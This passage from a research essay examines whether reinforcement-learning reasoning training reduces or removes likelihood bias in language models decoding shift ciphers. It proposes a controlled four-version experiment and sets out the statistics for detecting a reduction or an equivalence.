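None of the four studies directly varies output probability. The arithmetic answers are numbers whether the problem is about zoos or schools. The two answers to a parity question are equally common, and the targets in the grammar are single letters chosen regardless of how common they are. The inserted tasks in the OLMo experiments were rare, but the experiments did not compare likely answers with unlikely ones.

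Some of the experiments change how likely the reasoning is as text. A solution about schools uses words the model has seldom seen, but the model has also had less practice with such problems, so the two effects are mixed. The parity experiment separates them better. Its base model preferred the more common kind of response, a guess, and rewards reversed that preference. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning can overcome a habit of writing what was common in pretraining. But both kinds of response answered the same question, and the rarer kind was always right once the model had learned it.

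The artificial languages also don't create the strong expectations that cause likelihood bias in English. A model decoding "chanted" has been trained on a lot of text in which "changed" would fit better. No string in the grammar is a familiar phrase that could displace the correct one. A model could therefore improve greatly on rare procedures in these experiments and still replace an unlikely word with a likely one when it decodes English.

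### From small models to large ones

The 1% threshold cannot apply literally to commercial models. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 1% is 100 billion tokens, and no single shift cipher plausibly takes up that much of the web. Yet o1-preview decoded likely sentences about as well with a shift of 12 as with the more common shift of 13. A large corpus can contain many examples of a task even if they make up a tiny share of it, and a large model may retain more from each example.

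The OLMo results are consistent with this. In one comparison, Huang and colleagues inserted about ten examples of a word-comparison task into each batch of 4 million tokens, or about 0.001% of the text. Larger models formed a clearer internal ordering of the words than smaller ones. A model with 100 million parameters may therefore need far more exposure to a task than a commercial one, although comparing two words is much simpler than solving an arithmetic problem with 20 operations. Huang and colleagues did not test models above 4 billion parameters, so any estimate of how the threshold changes beyond that size is an extrapolation.

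In two of the studies, the researchers repeated their main result in models pretrained on ordinary text. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which included the working. The fine-tuned model did worse than one that had seen the working for every problem, but GRPO quickly raised it to that model's accuracy. It then kept improving, and its solutions no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. Tsilivis and colleagues think it was using what it had learned in its original pretraining, which they had not controlled.

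Abdulsalam and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. They replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless symbols so that the model could not rely on rules it had already learned. They then taught it to remove one element at a time. After this training, the model rarely solved circuits that required a shortcut, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each.

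The trained model also used a shortcut that training had never required, in 7 of the 9 circuits where it would have worked. That shortcut closely resembled two that training had required, since all three remove a part of the circuit whose value is constant. A fourth shortcut, which simplifies "(X and Y) or X" to X, has a different structure, and the model used it in none of the 11 circuits where it would have worked.

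## Experiments that would tell reduction from removal

To find out whether reasoning training reduces or removes likelihood bias, researchers would have to control a model's training and then test the model on items that differ in output probability. No published study appears to have done both. An open model with a few billion parameters would probably be large enough if it can sometimes decode a cipher when prompted.

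### Four versions of one model

All four versions start from the same base model. Ideally, its pretraining text is public, as it is for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, so that researchers can count how often each cipher appears in it.

1. The prompted version gets no further training. Its prompt contains a few worked examples that decode a string one letter per line.
2. The fine-tuned version learns by next-word prediction from correct chains of thought for a set of cipher questions.
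3. The ordinary-answer version trains on the same questions with GRPO and gets a reward only when its final answer is exactly right. Most of the answers are common words.
4. The unlikely-answer version also trains with GRPO, but nine in ten of its questions have answers like "xcbrouw".

The fine-tuned and ordinary-answer versions train on the same questions, so comparing them shows whether rewards affect the bias differently from imitation. Comparing the two GRPO versions shows whether the bias depends on which answers the model trained on.

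A program should write the chains for the fine-tuned version. The base model is right most often when the answer is a likely word, so most of its own successful chains would end in likely words. Using those chains would train the fine-tuned version on a different mix of answers from the ordinary-answer version's.

Training can also raise scores without improving the decoding. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short reinforcement learning mainly taught models to format their answers, and that longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), changing the rule for extracting answers from the same output raised a model's accuracy on school mathematics from 23% to 57%. All four versions therefore need the same answer format and extraction rule. A fifth version, rewarded only for format, would show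 how much of any change comes from formatting.

Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, is another possible confound. Prabhakar and colleagues report that GPT-4, using a chain of thought, decoded 30% of words in rot-13 at temperature 0, where it always takes the most probable token, but only 0.33% at temperature 1. Reinforcement learning often concentrates a model's probabilities, which has a similar effect to lowering the temperature. Testing every version of the model at both temperatures would show whether training did more than produce this effect.

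Trained versions may also write longer chains, so the researchers could test each version at several token limits, such as 250, 1,000 and 4,000, and compare versions that used about the same number of thinking tokens. They should report the counts for likely and unlikely answers separately. In one part of the test, a fixed layout with one letter per line would make the chains almost equally long.

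### Test items that vary one thing at a time

Shift ciphers suit this experiment because researchers can vary output probability, task frequency and the number of steps separately. When Prabhakar and colleagues varied all three, frequency and difficulty partly overlapped. A shift of 1, for example, is both common and easy. Choosing the shifts in advance would separate the effects more cleanly than their regression did:

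| Distance each letter moves | Common shift | Rare shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 2 and 4 |
| Long | 13 | 12 and 14 |

In the first row, the rare shifts average the same distance as the common one. In the second row, a model that takes the shorter way round the alphabet moves each letter 12 places for either rare shift and 13 for the common one. If the model still does better on the common shift, distance can't be the reason.

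Each shift then has answers at several levels of output probability. To vary the number of steps, an item can contain one string, two strings or many. All the strings in an item should come from the same probability level, so that longer items don't change the mix of probability levels.

Accuracy has to be well below 100%, and a well-trained model may need very long items for that. If a model gets each letter right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it decodes 69 letters without a mistake half the time. At 99.9% per letter, accuracy falls to 50% at about 690 letters. Greater length does raise difficulty. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), GPT-4o solved 78% of list-reordering puzzles when the shortest solution had 10 moves, and 34% when it had 30.

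The four versions will reach 50% at different lengths, so each should be tested on both a shared set of items, for direct comparison, and a set at its own 50% level, where a gap is easiest to see.

### What each explanation predicts

If the ordinary-answer version shows a smaller gap than the prompted version on the shared items, training may have reduced the noise in each step, taught a general procedure, or shifted the model's prior. Further tests would give different results under each of these explanations.

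| Explanation | Harder items | Untrained tasks | Effect of the training answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less noise per step | The gap returns | The gap remains wherever steps are noisy | Little difference between the GRPO versions |
| A general procedure | The gap stays closed | The gap stays closed | Little difference between the GRPO versions |
| A shifted prior | The gap stays closed only for answers like those in training | The gap closes only for answers like those in training | The gap shrinks or reverses after training on unlikely answers |

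If training only made the steps less noisy, the model would be unsure less often but would still rely on its prior when it was unsure. The gap in percentage points would return on longer items, while the gap in log-odds would stay about the same throughout.

A model that has learned to copy its decoded letters whatever they spell would still make mistakes on long items, but equally often for likely and unlikely answers. It should also show no gap between the two on tasks it never trained on, such as reversing a list of words or swapping articles.

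A shifted prior means that training has changed which answers the model treats as likely. After training on strings like "xcbrouw", the model might even turn real words into nonsense. Detecting this shift requires testing unlikely answers of a kind that neither GRPO version trained on, such as shuffled sentences of ordinary words. If the gap closes for nonsense strings but not for shuffled sentences, the prior has probably shifted toward nonsense strings rather than stopped affecting the model's answers.

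The explanations can also be true together. For instance, training might lower the weight of the prior without bringing it to zero. The log-odds gap would then narrow at every level of difficulty but never close, so the bias would be reduced but not removed.

A model may make fewer errors because each step is less noisy or because it has changed its method, and the two are hard to distinguish. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that reinforcement learning mainly led models to choose methods with high success rates, and that the success rate of each method sometimes hardly changed. A model that switches from guessing whole words to decoding them letter by letter will make fewer errors even if it decodes each letter no better than before. Researchers should therefore sort the chains of thought by method and compare error rates within each method.

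The predictions need numbers before the experiment starts. Guo and colleagues did this in part when they tested whether models fail at long puzzles because of their architecture or because of a preference that training could correct. They reasoned that if a preference was the cause, fine-tuning on correct chains of the ideal length should add at least 5 points, but it added only 0.9. However, they chose the 5-point threshold themselves, and supporters of the preference account had never proposed it. Researchers who disagree about likelihood bias could set the thresholds together.

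### A smaller experiment with a known prior

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, carried out an experiment with a similar logic. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million text games, so they knew exactly what the models had reason to expect. In one game, a key usually opens a chest. It fails by bad luck one time in five, but in a few games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If a share ν of the locks have changed, the chance that this one has changed after k failures of the key is

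$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

With 5% of locks changed, the chance that a given lock was changed is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching to the hammer is better once that chance passes about 44%.

Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly matching the calculated chances. After GRPO, they chose it 10% and 77% of the time. Training moved the models toward whichever choice earned more reward on average, rather than simply strengthening the familiar action, even though the key usually worked.

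This gives some support to the view that rewards can overcome a prior, but the models had often tried the hammer before training began. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made early switching rare in the pretraining games, at most about once in 232 decisions, none of 90 training runs learned to switch early. GRPO made early switching even rarer, cutting the hammer's small probability by a quarter to a half. The prior also concerned which tool would work, not which text was likely, so this experiment can't substitute for one that uses ciphers.

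### Supplying a correct chain

GPT-4 sometimes decoded every letter correctly and then wrote a more likely word. To measure how often the four versions do this, researchers can write a correct chain of reasoning for each item, insert it as if the model had produced it, and ask only for the final answer. Every version then gets the same correct letters. Using only a model's own correct chains is less reliable, because they may be few and may come from easier items.

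A correct answer after a supplied chain doesn't prove that the model used the chain, since it might decode the ciphertext again. Two variations help:

- Leave out the ciphertext, so that the letters in the chain are the only source of the answer.
- Change one letter of the chain, so that it spells "STAZ" when the ciphertext decodes to "STAY", or the reverse.

In the second variation, a model that copies exactly will follow the chain both times, while one that decodes the ciphertext again will contradict the chain both times. A model that writes "STAY" both times is choosing the likelier word.

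Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) ran a similar test with equations in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*. While a model was solving an equation, they sometimes replaced its next step with a random operation, such as adding 5 to both sides. This didn't change the answer, and a careful solver could undo it. Models that had learned to write out the current equation after every step were more accurate, but the random operations also disrupted them more easily.

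Exact copying could have the same drawback on ciphers, where it would have made GPT-4 much less accurate on likely words. So the researchers should report accuracy on likely and unlikely words separately, not just the gap between them.

If the gap disappears when the model is given a correct reasoning chain but remains when it writes its own, the bias acts while the model writes the steps or chooses between them. If the gap is just as large when the model is given a correct chain, the bias acts when the model gives its final answer.

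### Statistics for a reduction

To show a reduction, the researchers need to test whether training changes the effect of output probability. Statisticians call this an interaction. For one trained version and the prompted version, a simple regression is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 U + \beta_3\,(T \times U)$$

where p is the chance of a correct answer, T is 1 for the trained version and 0 for the prompted one, and U is 1 for unlikely answers and 0 for likely ones. The coefficient β₁ measures how much training helps with likely answers. If the prompted version is biased, β₂ is negative. A positive β₃ means that training narrowed the gap in log-odds. The full analysis would add terms for task frequency and number of steps.

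Researchers could detect a large reduction with fairly few test items. Suppose the prompted version decodes 51% of likely strings and 13% of unlikely ones, as GPT-4 did with sentences. If training halved the log-odds gap and left accuracy on likely strings at 51%, accuracy on unlikely strings would rise to about 28%. With about 250 items per condition, the researchers would have a 90% chance of detecting this reduction in the gap at the 5% significance level, ignoring differences between training runs.

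### Statistics for removal

Testing for removal requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the gap, in either direction, is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap above the margin and one to rule out a gap below minus the margin. With each test at the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between those two bounds.

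Take a margin of 3 points and a model that is right about half the time. With n likely and n unlikely items, the standard error of the gap is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the measured gap, so the measured gap must lie within 0.03 − 1.645 SE of zero. If the true gap is zero, the measured gap falls within 1.645 SE of zero 90% of the time. For 90% power, the two limits must be equal, so

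$$0.03 = (1.645 + 1.645)\,\mathrm{SE}, \qquad n = \frac{0.5 \times 3.29^2}{0.03^2} \approx 6{,}000$$

That makes about 6,000 items per condition, or 12,000 in all. The calculation uses a formula that *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) derives for numbers of training runs. The formula in Singh's paper replaces the second 1.645 with 1.28 and would give about 4,760 items per condition. With that many items, a model with no gap would pass only 80% of the time, because the measured gap can fall too far above or below zero.

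A margin of 3 percentage points at 50% accuracy corresponds to a log-odds gap of about 0.12, compared with GPT-4's gap of 1.94 on the cipher. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would require nine times as many items. Fewer items would be enough at high accuracy, but a ceiling effect could then hide the bias.

Matching the items can reduce the number needed. If every likely string is paired with an unlikely one of the same length and shift, only the pairs where the model gets one right and the other wrong affect the uncertainty. If such pairs make up a share d of the total and there is no true gap, the experiment needs 3.29² × d / 0.03² pairs. That is about 3,600 if d is 30%, and about 6,000, the same as without matching, if d is 50%, as it would be if the two results were unrelated.

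When two versions answer the same items, their results can be paired in the same way. Singh found that comparing compressed models with their originals took about a quarter as many items when results were paired. A reasoning-trained model probably differs more from its base model than a compressed model does from its original, so pairing would reduce the number of items by less here.

Sampling several answers per item also helps, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that accounts for it. But extra answers reduce only the noise from sampling answers, so if some items are harder than others, ten answers to each of 600 items give a less precise estimate than one answer to each of 6,000.

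### How many training runs

More test items can't make up for too few training runs, because two runs of the same recipe can produce different models and testing one doesn't show how the other would do. Knopov and Shvai recommend at least five runs per method. In one of their examples, two ways of training an image model differed by less than 0.006 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. With two runs each, the chance of showing that they were equivalent within 0.01 was about 3%. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken 12 runs each.

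The number of runs the cipher experiment needs depends on how much the measured gap varies from run to run. Adapting Knopov and Shvai's small-sample formula to one version's gap, with the same margin and power as before, gives 7 runs if the standard deviation is 2 points and 22 if it is 4.

The average over runs can also mislead. When the right action was rare in the experiment with keys and hammers, 138 of 210 runs learned to switch early for none of the nine rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 learned it for some. If half the runs of a cipher experiment removed the gap and half left it unchanged, the average would look like a partial reduction, even though no single model had one. The researchers should publish the gap for every run.

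Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict from the base model how likely a run was to succeed. They counted the groups expected to contain at least one success with the rare action. Runs with about 35 such groups had a 50% chance of succeeding, and runs with about 80 had a 90% chance. Runs with larger groups but the same total number of attempts were less successful, because a second success in the same group adds little.

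This matters most for the unlikely-answer version. If the base model gets an unlikely string right once in 1,000 attempts, it would take about 2,200 groups of 16 attempts to get an expected 35 successful groups, and about 5,000 to get 80. A pilot run is necessary because the exact threshold depends on the recipe and the model's size, and the largest model tested had only 85 million parameters. Both GRPO versions should also get about the same number of successful groups. Otherwise, the unlikely-answer version might keep its bias only because it had fewer successes to learn from.

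### Tokens and the scoring model

Unlikely strings usually split into more tokens than ordinary words, which may make them harder to spell. Prabhakar and colleagues avoided this by building every answer from a three-letter token and a four-letter one. Any model with a different vocabulary needs a new set of strings. Likely and unlikely strings should also use the same tokens equally often, so that only the combinations differ, and their encoded versions should have the same number of tokens.

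A spelling test can check whether any difference remains. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, and both got more than 99% right. The new experiment should run such a test on the strings it uses, because a model may spell "mariner" perfectly and still misspell nonsense strings.

Most studies estimate output probability with GPT-2, which assigns different probabilities than newer models do. For example, it may give a low probability to a product name that became common later. With an open model, researchers can score each string with the base model instead. They can use Prabhakar and colleagues' method, which places the string in the sentence 'The word is "…"' and takes the probability of the string and its closing quotation mark. GPT-2 can then serve as a check.

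The trained versions' scores should not be used to sort the items, because training may have changed them. But comparing those scores with the base model's directly tests whether the prior has shifted. If the unlikely-answer version gives nonsense strings much more probability than the base model does in that sentence, where there is nothing to decode, its prior has shifted.

### Memorized test material

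A model might do better on likely words only because it has memorized their encoded forms, as Musawi and Lu suggested for GPT-4o. If the pretraining text is public, researchers can search it for the encoded strings and remove any matches from the test.

A cipher with a random alphabet is a stronger control. The prompt gives a new key for each item, such as Q for A and F for B, so if the gap persists, memorized encoded words can't explain it. This cipher can't compare common shifts with rare ones, so it should supplement the shift ciphers. For both kinds of cipher, the training questions should contain none of the test strings.

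### Running code

A decoding program processes "STAY" and "STAZ" the same way, so a model that can run such a program may show almost no gap between likely and unlikely text. In Guo and colleagues' study, twelve models solved 17% to 42% of the harder reordering puzzles by reasoning alone and 76% to 94% when they could call an exact solver.

The solver made no mistakes, so the remaining errors arose where the models passed information to it or reported its results. Some were formatting or copying errors. Likelihood bias could cause errors at the same points when a model uses a program to solve a cipher. The model might correct an apparent typing error as it copies the text into its program, or report "STAY" when the program printed "STAZ".

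The main experiment should turn off every tool. A separate test with code allowed would show how well the whole system works for a user. If the gap closes with code but returns without it, the code has bypassed the bias and training has not removed it.

### Parts that work with closed models

Outsiders can test whether a closed model has a gap by varying output probability, task frequency and number of steps, lengthening the items until accuracy falls to about 50%, and running the equivalence test. They can also compare the number of thinking tokens where the developer reports it, as McCoy and colleagues did for o1-preview. Running 6,000 items per condition may be expensive, and the developer must let them switch tools off.

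Outside researchers can match the strings by tokens only if the tokenizer is public. They can put a correct chain of thought in the prompt, but a reasoning model may decode the text again in its hidden chain before answering. They should also use a fixed, dated version of the model. McCoy and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 reversed lists much better in the chat interface than in the dated version they tested.

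Without the base model, outsiders can't measure what the training changed. A developer could run the before-and-after comparison on its own models, using the same items, and publish the accuracies without releasing the models.
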